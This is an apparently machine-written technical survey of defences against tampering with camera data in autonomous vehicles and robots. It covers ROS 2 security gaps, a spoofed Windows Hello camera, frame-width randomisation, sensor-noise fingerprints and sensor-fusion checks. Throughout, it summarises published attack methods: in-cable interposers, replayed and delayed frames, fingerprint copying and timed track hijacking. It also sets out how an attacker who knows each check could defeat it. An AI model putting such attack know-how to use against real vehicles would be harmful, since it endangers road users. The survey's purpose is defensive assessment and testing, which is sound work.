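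The extensions are off by default. After an operator turns them on, a program with missing or faulty security files still starts, but without protection, according to the ROS 2 documentation's *ROS 2 Security*. A protected program will not communicate with an unprotected one, so an error in one program's files should soon become obvious. But if the camera and detector programs both look for their files in the wrong folder, both start unprotected and the robot appears to work normally. The operator can prevent this by choosing the "Enforce" setting, which stops programs without valid security files from starting.

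### Published weaknesses in ROS 2 security

Deng, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *On the (In)Security of Secure ROS2*, studied a fleet in which an attacker controls one robot. They found four weaknesses in three versions of ROS 2. Two let a robot keep permissions that its owner had withdrawn. The robot could present an old permission file with a still-valid signature, or not restart the program that was using the old permissions. The other two revealed information about the fleet, such as which programs exchange messages.

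In a simulation by Deng and colleagues, the attacker's robot kept its permission to publish another robot's position. It sent false positions more often than the real robot sent true ones, and the real robot crashed into obstacles. The same method might work on a camera topic if the attacker's robot had once been allowed to publish there, but they did not test images. An owner who never gives a second program that permission avoids the problem.

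ROS 2's maintainers acknowledged the findings and added instructions for revoking certificates by hand, but no complete automatic solution existed at the time. Deng and colleagues also note that messages did not identify their publisher and that SROS 2 kept no logs, so an investigator would have struggled to trace a false message.

Encryption also does not guarantee that a message is recent. *SoK: Cybersecurity Assessment of Humanoid Ecosystem* (2025) cites work by Lauser and colleagues, who found that an attacker can replay old messages even with DDS security enabled. The detector should therefore check the capture time of every image instead of relying on the middleware to reject old ones.

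A compromised host is a more basic problem. DiLuoffo, Michalson and Sunar (2019), in *Credential Masquerading and OpenSSL Spy*, note that DDS security assumes the operating system is secure and does not keep checking. They exploited this by using a program that spied on the encryption library and by changing a file that specifies where the middleware finds its sensitive data.

Shen and colleagues altered images and joint readings before they were published as messages, without stolen keys or administrator rights. Their code ran with the robot application's ordinary privileges. They repeated a task 100 times with SROS 2 and 100 times without it. The attack succeeded every time, meaning that the arm made unauthorised movements while the operator's display showed the normal task.

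Such code could arrive in a software container, a ready-made package that developers download to avoid a long installation. Shen and colleagues counted 4,429 ROS-related container images. About 4,400 came from outside the main verified publishers and accounted for 7.6 million downloads, roughly 10 per cent of the total. This suggests that many robots run code whose origin nobody has checked, but it is not evidence that the containers are malicious.

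To reduce this risk, a robot maker can run the camera driver in its own process, allow only signed software there, and keep third-party packages out. SROS 2 gives credentials to processes rather than to components, so any code in the camera's process can publish as the camera. In a stronger design, the TEE would tag each finished picture before it enters ROS 2, and the detector would check the tag. Malware in the camera program could then withhold pictures but not change them unnoticed.

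### How Windows answered a spoofed camera

Microsoft has deployed an isolated camera path on ordinary computers. Windows Hello lets people sign in with their face using an infrared camera. In 2021, the security company CyberArk built a USB device that imitated such a camera and played back infrared images of the computer's owner. The attacker needed the owner's infrared images and physical possession of the computer, according to Microsoft's *KB5005478—Windows Hello CVE-2021-34466* (2021). CyberArk warns in *Bypassing Windows Hello Without Masks or Plastic Surgery* (2021) that any sign-in system that accepts a plug-in USB camera could have the same weakness, though it tested only Windows Hello.

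Microsoft's July 2021 update restricted face sign-in to trusted cameras. People who already used face sign-in had to enter their PIN once after the update, and owners could also block all external cameras. Threatpost (2021) reported CyberArk's view that the attack still worked if a user lifted the restriction on external cameras.

A separate feature, Enhanced Sign-in Security, isolates the path inside the computer. Microsoft's *Windows Hello Enhanced Sign-in Security* explains that a hypervisor, a layer of software beneath the operating system, reserves regions of memory for protected processes. The camera writes its images directly into this memory, where the face-matching program reads them, so malware in the rest of Windows cannot reach the images. Windows also restricts access to the settings of the hardware that connects the camera, so a malicious program cannot redirect the data.

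This protection requires a compatible camera, chipset and driver, and the computer's manufacturer must set it up. It also prevents face sign-in with any external camera, even one with suitable security features. The University of Michigan's *Unable to Use External Webcam or Fingerprint Reader for Windows Hello* says the university enforces the protection on all the computers it manages and accepts this inconvenience. Elsewhere, users of recent Windows 11 versions can turn it off to sign in with an external camera.

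A robot maker could adopt the same arrangement more easily in one respect, because a robot's camera rarely changes. However, a detector has to process every frame within milliseconds, while face matching needs only a few images and can fall back on a PIN. Microsoft's account also does not mention a tag on the images sent from a built-in camera to the computer, so it is not evidence that the feature would detect a device inserted in the cable between them.

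## Detecting tampering when the camera cannot authenticate its data

Many cameras cannot compute authentication tags, and replacing them may cost too much. The owner can still look for signs of tampering in the images, in the data that accompanies them, or in the readings of other sensors. Each check compares a frame with what a genuine one should look like, so an attacker who knows about the check can try to satisfy it. Good results against attackers who did not know about a check are therefore weak evidence that it will detect those who do.

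The table lists the options roughly in order of cost.

| Check | What it needs | Attacker it can stop | Attacker who can get past it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frame numbers, timestamps and image settings | A small program on the network | Someone who sends recorded frames without reading the live stream | Someone who copies the live values |
| Comparison with the previous frame | The same program, with more computing power | Someone who replaces the whole picture | Someone who pastes in a small patch |
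| Random changes of frame width | Permission to send commands to the camera | Someone on the network who prepares frames in advance | Someone who reads the requested width, or edits genuine frames in the cable |
| Sensor-noise fingerprint | Reference images and heavy computation | Someone who sends another camera's pictures | Someone who replays the camera's own frames or copies its fingerprint |
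| Detection or removal of adversarial patterns | Spare computing power beside the detector | Someone who uses a known type of perturbation | Someone who pastes in an ordinary picture |
| Agreement with another sensor | A lidar, radar or second camera on a separate path | Someone who controls only one camera link | Someone who falsifies both sensors |

### Comparing each frame with the last

Peri and Wool built seven passive checks, which monitor the traffic without changing it. Their program runs on the same Ethernet network as the camera, so an owner could add it to a finished car without altering the camera or the driving software. The first four checks use the data sent with each frame, and the other three use the picture.

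- The settings check confirms that the width, height and colour encoding have not changed.
- The frame-number check confirms that each number follows the last, with some allowance for lost packets.
- The timestamp check confirms that the gap between two frames fits the frame rate.
- The clock check compares the timestamps with an outside clock.
- The frame-difference check averages the squared difference between each pixel and the same pixel in the previous frame. It raises an alarm if the result is too small, because a moving camera does not take the same picture twice.
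- The colour check sorts pixels into 50 bands of hue and 60 of saturation, and raises an alarm if this histogram changes too much between frames. It ignores brightness, so changes in lighting affect it less.
- The motion check uses optical flow. It picks out corners in one frame, looks for them in the next, and raises an alarm if they match poorly.

In one trial, Peri and Wool stopped the camera and repeatedly sent the same picture of a stop sign. The false frames had the right settings and continued the camera's numbering, but their timestamps started from zero. The settings check raised no alarm. The frame-number check reacted only at the end of the attack, when the real camera resumed with a number that did not fit. It also gave a false alarm after a lost packet. The frame-difference check raised an alarm throughout the attack, while the colour and motion checks reacted only at the switch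 to the false picture and back.

Together, the checks easily caught this attack. But an attacker who reads the live stream can copy its timestamps and send a moving video instead of a still picture.

For a larger test of the colour and motion checks, Peri and Wool added 100,000 pairs of frames from BDD100K, a public collection of driving videos, to the 10,000 pairs from their own car.

| Attack | Colour check | Motion check |
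|---|---|---|
| Full frame | Few errors, and none for the stop sign on their own data | Few errors |
| Stripe | Acceptable | Very poor |
| Patch | No better than chance on BDD100K, some success with the stop sign on their own data | No better than chance on BDD100K |

A small patch barely changes the picture's overall colours and covers few of the corners that the motion check tracks. The study's own recordings were made in spring daylight around one university, so the more varied BDD100K videos are probably a better guide to ordinary driving.

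Even full frames can cause trouble. When the false picture showed a red light, the share of missed attacks fell below 1 per cent only if the check also raised false alarms on more than 5 per cent of genuine frames. At 20 frames per second, that is

20 × 0.05 = 1 false alarm per second.

If the software waits for several alarms in a row before reacting, it could miss an attack. The colour check responds mainly to the switch between real and false pictures, which may affect only one frame at the start of the attack and one at the end.

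### Changing the frame width at random

Peri and Wool also designed an active check. Before each frame, the defender's program requests a slightly different width from the camera, chosen at random, and verifies that the frame arrives with that width. An attacker who prepared frames in advance has to guess the width.

The width must be even because of the Bayer pattern. With b random bits per frame, the program chooses among 2^b widths:

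width = 1936 − 2k, where k is a whole number from 0 to 2^b − 1.

Two bits allow widths of 1936, 1934, 1932 and 1930 pixels. Using three bits removes at most 14 columns, or 0.7 per cent of the picture. Peri and Wool generated the random bits with RC4, an old cipher with known weaknesses, so a new system should use a modern generator.

The camera sometimes applies a command one frame late, so the program accepts a frame that matches either of the last two requests. A full false frame of fixed width has a 1/2^b chance of matching any one request. To detect it, the program needs both requests to differ from the frame's width, which has a probability of

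(1 − 1/2^b)².

Peri and Wool tested this by sending 3,871 false frames over the live link while driving in towns and on highways, by day and by night. The camera ran at 5 frames per second. The last column combines their counts from all four conditions.

| Bits | Possible widths | Detection predicted | Measured in each condition | Measured overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 25% | 16–19% | 16.7% |
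| 2 | 4 | 56% | 39–44% | 43.2% |
| 3 | 8 | 77% | 69–75% | 73.3% |

Peri and Wool describe the measured rates as close to the predicted ones, but every measured rate is lower than predicted, and with one bit it is about a third lower.

A false stripe or patch does not change the frame's declared width, so it raises no alarm. However, a wrong guess distorts it. If the attacker prepares rows of 1936 pixels and the real frame has rows of 1934, each false row starts two pixels further along than the one above. Over the 135 rows of a stop sign, the shift grows to

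135 × 2 = 270 pixels,

which is twice the width of a square patch of that height. Some values also land under the wrong colour filter, and in some examples the red sign turned green. The detector then usually fails to recognise it. The check therefore blocks the attack without detecting it, and the probability of a wrong guess is 1 − 1/2^b, or 87.5 per cent with three bits.

To test this, Peri and Wool edited recorded frames using 204 photographs of stop signs that the detector could recognise. With three bits, the longest unbroken run of recognised signs was equivalent to 0.15 seconds at 20 frames per second, for both stripes and patches. For full frames on the live link, the longest undetected run was equivalent to 0.2 seconds.

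### How long would the attacker have to wait?

To stop a car, the false sign must appear for at least 2.58 seconds, or 52 consecutive frames at 20 frames per second. Peri and Wool calculate that an attacker facing the one-bit check would have to wait about 15 million years on average for such a run. To test the claim, let p be the chance that one false frame succeeds, and Eᵣ the average number of attempts needed for r successes in a row. An attacker who has r − 1 successes needs one more attempt, and starts again if it fails. This gives

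Eᵣ = (Eᵣ₋₁ + 1) / p,

which works out to 1/p + 1/p² + … + 1/pʳ.

A stripe or patch has the right width half the time, so p = 1/2 and

2 + 4 + 8 + … + 2⁵² ≈ 9 × 10¹⁵ frames.

At 20 frames per second, that is about 14 million years, so the claim holds for stripes and patches.

It does not hold for full frames. The one-bit check detects only 25 per cent of them, so p = 3/4, and the same formula gives 12.6 million frames, or about a week. Even this is an overestimate, because the formula assumes that each frame succeeds or fails independently. The program accepts either of the last two widths, so one matching request lets two frames through, and the attacker fails only after two wrong requests in a row. Counting the sequences without two wrong requests in a row gives an average of about 338,000 frames, or 4.7 hours. The same calculation gives about 13,000 years with two bits and about 2 trillion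 years with three.

During those 4.7 hours, a quarter of the false frames would raise an alarm, and the first alarm would come after about a quarter of a second on average. The long waiting times therefore matter mainly if the vehicle ignores alarms. Stripes and patches raise no alarms, so the defence against them depends entirely on spoiling the sign.

The average wait of 14 million years also depends on two assumptions. One is that the detector never recognises a distorted sign. With one bit, a wrong width is off by only two pixels, and most of the distorted signs that the detector still recognised were off by that amount. If the detector recognised one in ten distorted signs, p would rise to 0.55 and the average wait would fall to about 110,000 years.

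The check also assumes that the car needs to detect a sign in consecutive frames, but a tracker may keep an object through a few missed frames. With one bit, half of the false signs arrive undistorted, which might be enough for such a tracker, while with three bits only one in eight does. Peri and Wool ran a detector on each frame separately, so anyone adopting the check should use three bits and test it with the vehicle's own tracker.

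### An attacker who knows about the width check

Peri and Wool acknowledge that an attacker who can read the control channel can defeat the check. The attacker prepares a version of the false picture for each width, reads the current request and sends the matching version. Three bits require only eight versions. PlaxidityX's attack on an automotive Ethernet camera showed that reading the commands is realistic.

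An attacker may not need access to the control channel. In GigE Vision, the first packet of each frame contains the frame's width, so an attacker who sees that packet might have time to choose a matching stripe for rows further down the picture. The published tests do not cover this.

An attacker with a device in the cable does not have to guess, because the device can add a fixed perturbation to each genuine frame as it passes and leave the width unchanged. Malicious software on the host can do the same after the frame arrives. The check is therefore useful against someone who has taken over another unit on the vehicle's network, but it cannot replace authentication where a workshop or owner can reach the cable.

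Peri and Wool also suggest varying other settings. Randomly changing the height makes full frames harder to fake but does not help against stripes or patches. Changing the exposure or gain alters the picture's brightness, which is harder to verify than its width and which a device in the cable could imitate.

### Sensor-noise fingerprints

Manufacturing imperfections make some pixels in a sensor slightly more sensitive to light than others. The pattern differs between sensors and lasts for years, so forensic examiners use it as a fingerprint to link a photograph to a camera.

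To measure it, an examiner removes the noise from an image I with a filter F and keeps what the filter took out:

W = I − F(I).

One such residual is mostly random noise. Combining several images cancels much of that noise and leaves the fingerprint:

K = Σ WᵢIᵢ / Σ Iᵢ².

The examiner then measures how strongly the residual of a questioned image matches K. The score is the peak-to-correlation energy, which compares the strongest match with the background level. According to *Boon or Bane* (Klier and Baier, 2026), examiners generally count a score above 60 as a match.

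A vehicle could store its camera's fingerprint at installation and compare later frames with it. The comparison might expose a substituted camera or a video from elsewhere. It could also find local edits, because pasted content lacks the expected fingerprint. *SPN-CNN* (2020) describes finding such edits by testing an image one small window at a time, and recommends combining several frames when strong compression has weakened the fingerprint. *Video Forgery Detection for Surveillance Cameras* (2025) describes similar methods for finding partly altered surveillance video. Examiners normally work on stored files, so an assessor would have to test whether a vehicle's computer can keep up with live frames.

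Several attacks on the link leave the camera's fingerprint fully or partly intact. A replayed frame from the same camera has the correct fingerprint, and a genuine frame with a small perturbation added keeps at least part of it. Hasan and colleagues' method of hiding pedestrians copies background from the same position in an earlier frame, so even the pasted pixels come from the correct part of the sensor.

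An attacker can also copy the fingerprint into a false picture. Geradts (2026), in *Evaluating the Robustness of PRNU Source-Camera Attribution to the Fingerprint-Copy Attack*, simulated this 100 times. In each trial, the attacker estimated the target camera's fingerprint from 10 of its images and added a scaled copy to a picture from another camera:

I′ = I + αIK.

The scale α was just large enough to raise the match score from about 0 to 60. The average distortion was 59.2 decibels, a typical change of about 0.3 levels out of 255 on an 8-bit scale.

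Geradts then applied a countermeasure called the triangle test. The copied fingerprint contains traces of noise from the images the attacker used, so the forgery resembles those images more than it should. For every pair of suspected source images, the test multiplies three correlations: the forgery with the first, the forgery with the second, and the two with each other. A large product suggests copying. With the threshold set to flag 5 per cent of innocent images, the test caught every forgery. With a more conventional threshold of three standard deviations, it flagged 13 per cent of innocent images.

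These results probably overstate how well the test would work on a vehicle:

- The innocent images came from unrelated cameras. A vehicle has to distinguish forgeries from genuine frames that carry the same fingerprint.
- The examiner needs the images that the attacker copied from. An interposer can take them from the live stream, and the vehicle may not have recorded them.
- A false-alarm rate of 5 per cent would again mean one alarm per second.
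- The simulated sensors were simpler than real ones, and Geradts warns that the thresholds do not carry over to casework.

Geradts also deliberately left out refinements for evading the triangle test, so the forgeries do not represent an attacker who knew about it. *Anti-Forensics of Camera Identification and the Triangle Test by Improved Fingerprint-Copy Attack* (2017) describes an attack aimed at both the ordinary fingerprint match and the triangle test. Newer attacks use neural networks to transfer a camera's traces, and Geradts describes explainable detection of these attacks as an open problem.

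*On the Security and Applicability of Fragile Camera Fingerprints* (Quiring, Kirchner and Rieck, 2019) examines a defence that relies on the owner having uncompressed images with the full fingerprint, while an attacker who uses published photographs has only compressed ones. An interposer on a raw video link receives the same uncompressed frames as the owner, so the owner loses this advantage.

Fingerprints can also match by accident. Klier and Baier compared AI-generated pictures with the fingerprints of 22 smartphones. At the usual threshold of 60, every test picture from ChatGPT 5 matched every phone, and 61 per cent of the comparisons using pictures from Adobe's Firefly Image 4 were matches. Using only the central 512 × 512 pixels eliminated these false matches without reducing the correct ones. A threshold taken from forensic practice is therefore unsafe for a vehicle until someone has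 tested it with the vehicle's camera and with generated pictures.

### Detecting and removing adversarial patterns

*Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) summarises the main other defences, which target the perturbation itself. One checks the image for unusual regions. Another, often called purification, filters the image before the detector uses it. In adversarial training, developers train the detector on perturbed images as well as clean ones, but this takes a lot of computing power, and the detector can still fail against a new kind of attack. Developers can also train several differently sampled versions of a network, which makes it harder for an attacker to calculate a single perturbation.

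Purification often does much worse against an attacker who plans for it, as JPEG compression did in Zhang, Dong and Heide's tests.

Video gives the defender more information than a single frame. *ADoPT* (2023) describes AdvIT, which estimates how each pixel moves between frames and checks whether that motion is consistent over time. A pattern that an attacker recomputes for each frame may not move with the scene. A universal perturbation stays fixed in the image, so it should stand out while the vehicle is moving, but this would need testing with the small changes an interposer can use.

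PercepGuard, the method in *That Person Moves Like A Car*, checks the detector's output instead of the pixels. It compares each object's class with the way its bounding box moves. If an object labelled a pedestrian moves like a car, the label is probably wrong. The method also accounts for the vehicle's own speed. Unlike most of the defences here, it has been tested against attackers who knew about it, and it detected 99 per cent of those attacks with a false-positive rate of 5 per cent.

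PercepGuard targets misclassification, so it has nothing to check if a pedestrian vanishes and leaves no track. It could also miss a false stop sign that grows at the right rate as the car approaches, because the sign would appear to move as a real one does.

*PhySense* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2024) combines more kinds of evidence. It represents the objects in a scene and their relationships as a graph covering several frames, and uses a statistical model to find implausible combinations. It runs steps of this work in parallel to meet a vehicle's time limits, and the paper reports resilience to attackers who adapt to it. The system was designed for physical attacks, so the results do not show how well it would work against an attacker who can rewrite every pixel of every frame.

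Methods that look for perturbations do not help much against tampering that uses real image content. An attacker can insert a photograph of a real stop sign or paste real background over a pedestrian, and neither contains an adversarial pattern.

### Agreement with other sensors

A lidar measures distances with laser pulses, and a radar does so with radio waves. If the camera shows a clear road but the lidar detects a solid object ten metres ahead, one of them must be wrong. An attacker with access only to the camera link cannot change the lidar or radar data, so disagreement between the camera and either sensor is one of the better signs of tampering.

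Many vehicles already combine data from their sensors, but this fusion is designed to produce the best overall estimate, not necessarily to check one sensor against another. Zhou and colleagues tested five models that combine camera and radar data. Strong simulated motion blur of the camera image lowered the mAP of the two object detectors among them by about a quarter, while removing 70 per cent of the radar points lowered it by less than 3 per cent. The models relied mainly on the camera, so the radar did little to correct for a degraded image. These attacks were untargeted, and the study excluded attacks on communication links and simultaneous attacks on both sensors.

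*What Would Trojans Do?* (2023) found nearly the opposite for cameras combined with lidar. Attacks on the camera alone had minimal effect on safety because the fusion software relied heavily on the lidar. An assessor therefore needs to know which sensor the software relies on when the two disagree before assuming that a second sensor protects the vehicle. The paper also proposes a monitor that checks for unequal evidence from the two sensors and a different way of combining their tracks, which together greatly reduced the success of attacks.

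How a vehicle can check the camera's data also depends on the type of object. A lidar can show whether there is a solid object where the camera reports a pedestrian, but not whether a traffic light is red. To check signs and lights, the vehicle needs a second camera or a map. Kühr and colleagues mention methods that combine camera and map data, and note that researchers have hardly explored the security value of digital signals sent by the signs and lights.

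Software that discards every lidar object the camera does not confirm can ignore a real obstacle. *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) gives the example of a camera that misses an obstacle in poor light while the lidar detects it. The vehicle should treat a disagreement between the sensors as a reason for caution, not as proof that the object is false.

Agreement is also weak evidence if the attacker can reach both sensors. Khan and Hasan (2026), in *Cross-Modal Phantom*, inserted a picture of a car or pedestrian into the camera data and matching points into the lidar data, for 400 recorded scenes. The perception model accepted the false object in 342 of them:

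342 / 400 = 85.5 per cent.

The researchers intended the experiment to represent an attack with lasers and electromagnetic interference, but they edited the data directly, which is closer to what someone with access to both data streams could do. The total does not show how much each sensor contributed, and the model might have detected some of the false objects from the lidar points alone.

A second camera has the same limitation, and it often shares hardware with the first. Objects appear at slightly different positions in two cameras mounted side by side. For cameras 0.3 metres apart with a focal length equivalent to 1,000 pixels, an object 20 metres away shifts by

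1,000 × 0.3 / 20 = 15 pixels.

Comparing the two images from a stereo camera can reveal a false pedestrian inserted into only one of them, because the other has no matching figure. But if both streams pass through the same switch or deserialiser, the attacker can add a copy to the second image, shifted sideways by, for example, 15 pixels. Using separate cables and receivers for the two streams makes this considerably harder.

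Delays are a problem for all these comparisons. In *Temporal Misalignment Attacks against Multimodal Perception in Autonomous Driving*, Shahriar, Al Barat and colleagues delivered some of the genuine sensor data late, with timestamps that made it look current. Delaying the camera by three frames lowered car-tracking accuracy by 73 per cent, and delaying the lidar by a single frame cut the mAP for cars by up to 88.5 per cent. In a simulation with complete driving software, such delays led to collisions and braking for objects that were no longer there.

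Every picture in this attack comes from the right camera and shows a real scene, so neither a noise fingerprint nor a search for perturbations would detect it. Shahriar and colleagues also point out that neither PercepGuard nor the method in *PhyScout* (Xu, Deng and colleagues, 2024), which looks for conflicts between sensors and over time, checks whether data is current. Peri and Wool's random widths could help. A frame that arrives three frames late has the width from an old request. With three bits, that width would match one of the two most recent requests only about 23 per cent of the time.

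## Testing a protected system and handling a failed check

A false frame does harm only if the vehicle acts on it, and whether the vehicle brakes also depends on a tracker, a planner and often other sensors. The owner therefore needs to find out how many false frames in a row can get past the checks and how many it takes to cause a dangerous manoeuvre, and the first number has to be smaller.

### From a wrong frame to a wrong manoeuvre

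A tracker typically starts to follow an object only after the detector has reported it in several frames, and drops it only after several frames without a detection, so brief errors often have no effect. To measure how detection errors affect driving, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, filmed printed stop signs with published attack patterns on them, recorded how often four detectors missed the signs at each distance, and fed those miss rates into a driving simulator with a tracker, a planner and controls. The most effective pattern hid the sign in 71.2 per cent of frames, but the simulated car still obeyed the sign in every run at 25, 30 and 35 mph.

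The misses came at the wrong distances. At 30 mph, the car needs about 15 metres to brake. Between 20 and 15 metres from one of the signs, YOLOv3 still detected it in 90.4 per cent of frames. The car covers those 5 metres in about seven frames at 20 frames per second, and if each frame fails independently, the chance of missing the sign in all seven is

0.096⁷ ≈ 0.00000008, or about one in 13 million.

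When Wang and colleagues redesigned the patterns to account for the car's braking and the sign's apparent size, the violation rate rose by around 70 percentage points. A device in the cable doesn't have this problem with distance, so the failure of the earlier patterns is much less reassuring about cables than about stickers.

An attacker on the link can also time changes to do the most damage. *ML-driven Malware that Targets AV Safety* assumes a tap on the camera's Ethernet cable and simulates Apollo, Baidu's driving software, with two cameras and a lidar. A small neural network predicts the best time to attack from distance, speed and acceleration. With this timing, 299 of 568 runs (52.6 per cent) ended in an accident, compared with 29 (5.1 per cent) when the changes began at random times. Some of these accidents may have been near misses, since the simulator halts at close range and the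 study counts any run in which the safety margin falls below 4 metres as an accident. Hiding a pedestrian took a median of 14 frames at 15 frames per second, or 0.9 seconds. Hiding a car took 48 frames, or 3.2 seconds, because the lidar recognised cars from further away.

Tracking can help the attacker. In *ControlLoc*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) mounted a screen on the back of a car. For one frame, the screen made the detector place the car's box slightly to one side, and for the next three it hid the car from the detector. The shifted box was close enough for the tracker to accept, so the tracker inferred sideways motion and kept extending that path while the car was hidden. When the true box returned, it was too far from the predicted position to match.

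On recorded driving videos, a successful attack needed 2.8 frames on average. The screen worked in 79 per cent of tests with a real car. Ma and colleagues then fed the measured false movements to Apollo in a simulator, which caused a collision or a needless emergency stop in 77.5 per cent of runs. The paper's abstract gives different figures, 72.5 per cent for collisions and 96.3 per cent for stops. The attack did worse in some tests at 10 km/h, partly because the false path could expire before the car reached the obstacle.

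An interposer could write the same few frames directly. Four frames, or 0.2 seconds at 20 frames per second, is also the longest run of full false frames that got past Peri and Wool's three-bit width check. A run that short may be enough to hijack a track, although a false stop sign needs 52 frames. The track-hijacking attack also got past PercepGuard, which compares an object's class with its motion, in 98.8 per cent of cases, because a car's hijacked track still matches the way a car moves.

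An attacker does not have to alter every frame. Yoon, Jafarnejadsani and Voulgaris (2022), in *Learning When to Use Adaptive Adversarial Image Perturbations against Autonomous Vehicles*, trained malware to decide frame by frame whether to attack. In a simulated car-following task, malware that altered 73 per cent of frames caused collisions in 76 per cent of runs, about as many as a version that altered every frame. In a traffic task that used a multi-object tracker, the same two methods caused collisions in 10 and 2 per cent of runs respectively, compared with 6 per cent with no attack, though a simpler variant reached 30 per cent. The two tasks also differed in other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the tracker's effect. Yoon and colleagues also crashed a small real drone after ten minutes of training.

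An object's perceived position may also drift slowly. In *Still Camouflage, Moving Illusion* (2026), a fixed pattern on a vehicle shifted the vehicle's perceived position by up to 0.70 metres as the viewing angle changed, and caused hard braking in up to 66.7 per cent of attempts.

### Does a second sensor help?

Peri and Wool claim that other sensors do not help because vehicles brake on one confident detection. They base this on *Phantom of the ADAS* (Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues, 2020), in which a Tesla Model X and a Mobileye 630 treated images without depth as real objects, even when the images appeared for only a few milliseconds. The Mobileye 630 is camera-based, so only the Tesla result is relevant to sensor fusion. The explanation is also an inference, since the study's researchers said in comments published by Security Affairs that a "better safe than sorry" policy was probably the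 reason.

For traffic lights, the claim holds under any policy, because neither radar nor lidar can distinguish red from green. For false or displaced obstacles, whether it holds depends on which sensor the software relies on most. Ma and colleagues' attack succeeded in 76.8 per cent of runs when the camera was Apollo's main sensor, but when lidar was the main sensor, the software could often correct the error.

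Braking when any one sensor is confident helps protect against attacks that erase objects from the camera image, provided the software keeps the other sensor's detections. The camera–radar systems that Zhou and colleagues examined commonly propose objects from the camera image first, then keep only the radar points that match one of those objects. If the camera misses a pedestrian, such software may also discard the radar points for that pedestrian. An owner can check for this on a test bench by removing an object from the camera frames alone and seeing whether the vehicle still brakes.

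### A test plan for the owner

The tests should use the vehicle's production software and security settings, because a replay test run in other software can give the wrong result. Peri and Wool note that the default software for their camera does not check frame numbers, while MATLAB's image acquisition toolbox raises an error when someone replays an old frame.

The expected responses below are for a link with authentication.

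| Test | What the tester does | Expected response |
|---|---|---|
| Substituted camera | Connects a camera without valid credentials, then a genuine one from another vehicle | The computer refuses both and passes no picture to the detector |
| Replayed frames | Sends valid frames from a minute earlier, then from an earlier journey | The computer rejects the first old frame |
| Altered rows | Changes one row, then 65, then all of them, in different parts of the picture; also removes the tag | The computer rejects each frame before the detector uses it |
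| Delayed frames | Holds every frame for a fixed time, then for slightly longer each time | The computer rejects frames that exceed the age limit |
| Altered control commands | Changes exposure and gain, and tells the camera to stop | The sensor ignores the commands |
| Normal packet loss | Drops packets at the worst rate seen in ordinary use | The computer discards incomplete frames without a tampering alarm |

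The age limit for a frame depends on speed. At 50 km/h, a limit of 100 milliseconds allows the vehicle to travel 1.4 metres before the frame is rejected. To allow for packet loss, Peri and Wool suggest linking the frame number to the timestamp. If the number jumps by two, the timestamp should advance by two frame intervals. This test tolerates a lost frame but catches a replacement with the wrong timestamp.

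The tester should record four figures for each attack:

- the detection rate, or the share of false frames that the computer rejects
- false alarms per hour of normal driving, with the same settings
- the delay from the first false frame to its rejection, and from there to the vehicle's response
- the longest undetected run, in frames as well as seconds

The longest run means little without the length of the test. If each false frame has a chance p of getting through, the longest run to expect in n independent frames is roughly

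ln(n(1 − p)) / ln(1/p).

Peri and Wool's three-bit check let through 26.7 per cent of 1,040 false frames. For that test, the formula gives a longest run of about five consecutive false frames passing the check, close to the four they observed. For an hour-long attack at 20 frames per second, it gives about eight.

An authentication check should catch every false frame, but a short test cannot prove that it does. By a common rule of thumb, if the check misses nothing in n independent trials, the tester can be 95 per cent confident that its miss rate is below 3/n. To support a detection rate of 99.9 per cent, the tester needs about 3,000 false frames without a miss. These should come from many separate attempts, because frames from one replay mostly repeat the same trial.

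### Test benches and legitimate frame injection

Engineers also replace camera frames with recorded or simulated video on a test bench to see how the vehicle's computer handles a rare event. A properly protected computer will reject this video, which tempts developers to leave a way around the check.

A safer arrangement is to give the bench its own credentials, which only development computers accept. Alternatively, engineers can inject the video after the check, on a computer that they never install in a customer's vehicle. Either way, the test plan must also confirm that a production computer rejects the bench's frames.

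Testers can use the open testbed by Kühr and colleagues to examine how far a change survives the ISP. It saves the same exposure as a raw image and as a processed picture, calculates the difference between two pictures in a chosen region, and runs an object detector on the result. Testers can therefore see how altered rows affect the detector's output. The testbed's results do not cover a SerDes link or another manufacturer's ISP.

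The owner can estimate the effect on driving using Wang and colleagues' method, which is to measure how often the attack succeeds on the real link and then apply the same error rate in a simulator that runs the vehicle's own tracker and planner.

### False alarms at 20 frames per second

A camera running at 20 frames per second delivers

20 × 3,600 = 72,000 frames per hour.

At 20 frames per second, a check that wrongly rejects one genuine frame in 1,000 raises 72 false alarms per hour. At a rate of one in 10 million, it raises one every 139 hours, but a fleet of 1,000 cars that each drive for an hour a day would still have about seven a day. To show that a check is this reliable, the owner needs 30 million genuine frames without an alarm, or about 417 hours of driving.

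Transmission errors can make frames fail authentication even without an attack. Suppose a link corrupts one bit in 10¹² and does not resend damaged data. A raw frame of 2.35 MB has 18.8 million bits, so roughly one frame in 53,000 fails its check, or one every 44 minutes.

Waiting for three failures in a row greatly reduces false alarms. If one check in 1,000 fails falsely and the failures are independent, three in a row take about 14,000 hours on average to occur. In practice, however, failures cluster, because a fault such as a loose connector spoils many frames at once. The rule also lets an attacker alter two frames, leave the next one alone and repeat this indefinitely.

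The computer can discard every frame that fails the check, which loses only 50 milliseconds of video, and use the number of failures to decide whether to change how the vehicle drives. It should count both consecutive failures and total failures over a second or two, to catch attackers who leave some frames untouched.

### What the vehicle should do after a failed check

The thresholds below are illustrations for a car. An owner should set them from the vehicle's own tests.

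| Time without a valid frame | Distance at 50 km/h | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 s (one frame) | 0.7 m | Discard the frame and record the failure |
| 0.15 s | 2.1 m | Stop relying on this camera and use other sensors |
| 0.5 s | 7 m | Slow down and leave more space |
| 2 s | 28 m | Hand over to the driver, or stop in a safe place |

After **discarding a frame**, the software must signal to the tracker that there is no new picture, so that the tracker continues to predict where each object is. If the software instead sends an empty list of detections, the tracker treats the road as clear and eventually deletes the pedestrian, which is the same result as a successful vanishing attack.

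**Switching sensors** works only if the remaining sensors are good enough on their own. *Reliability-Driven LiDAR-Camera Fusion for Robust 3D Object Detection* (2025) warns that many systems combine sensors in fixed proportions, so a fault in one can severely degrade the combined result. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, even the mildest vertical motion blur in the camera image multiplied one camera–radar model's average distance error by 3.5. The software should therefore exclude a failed camera completely, and its designers should test it with the camera excluded.

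Slowing down is usually the best early response. Halving the speed cuts the braking distance to a quarter. It also gives a hijacked track more time to expire, as in Ma and colleagues' slower tests.

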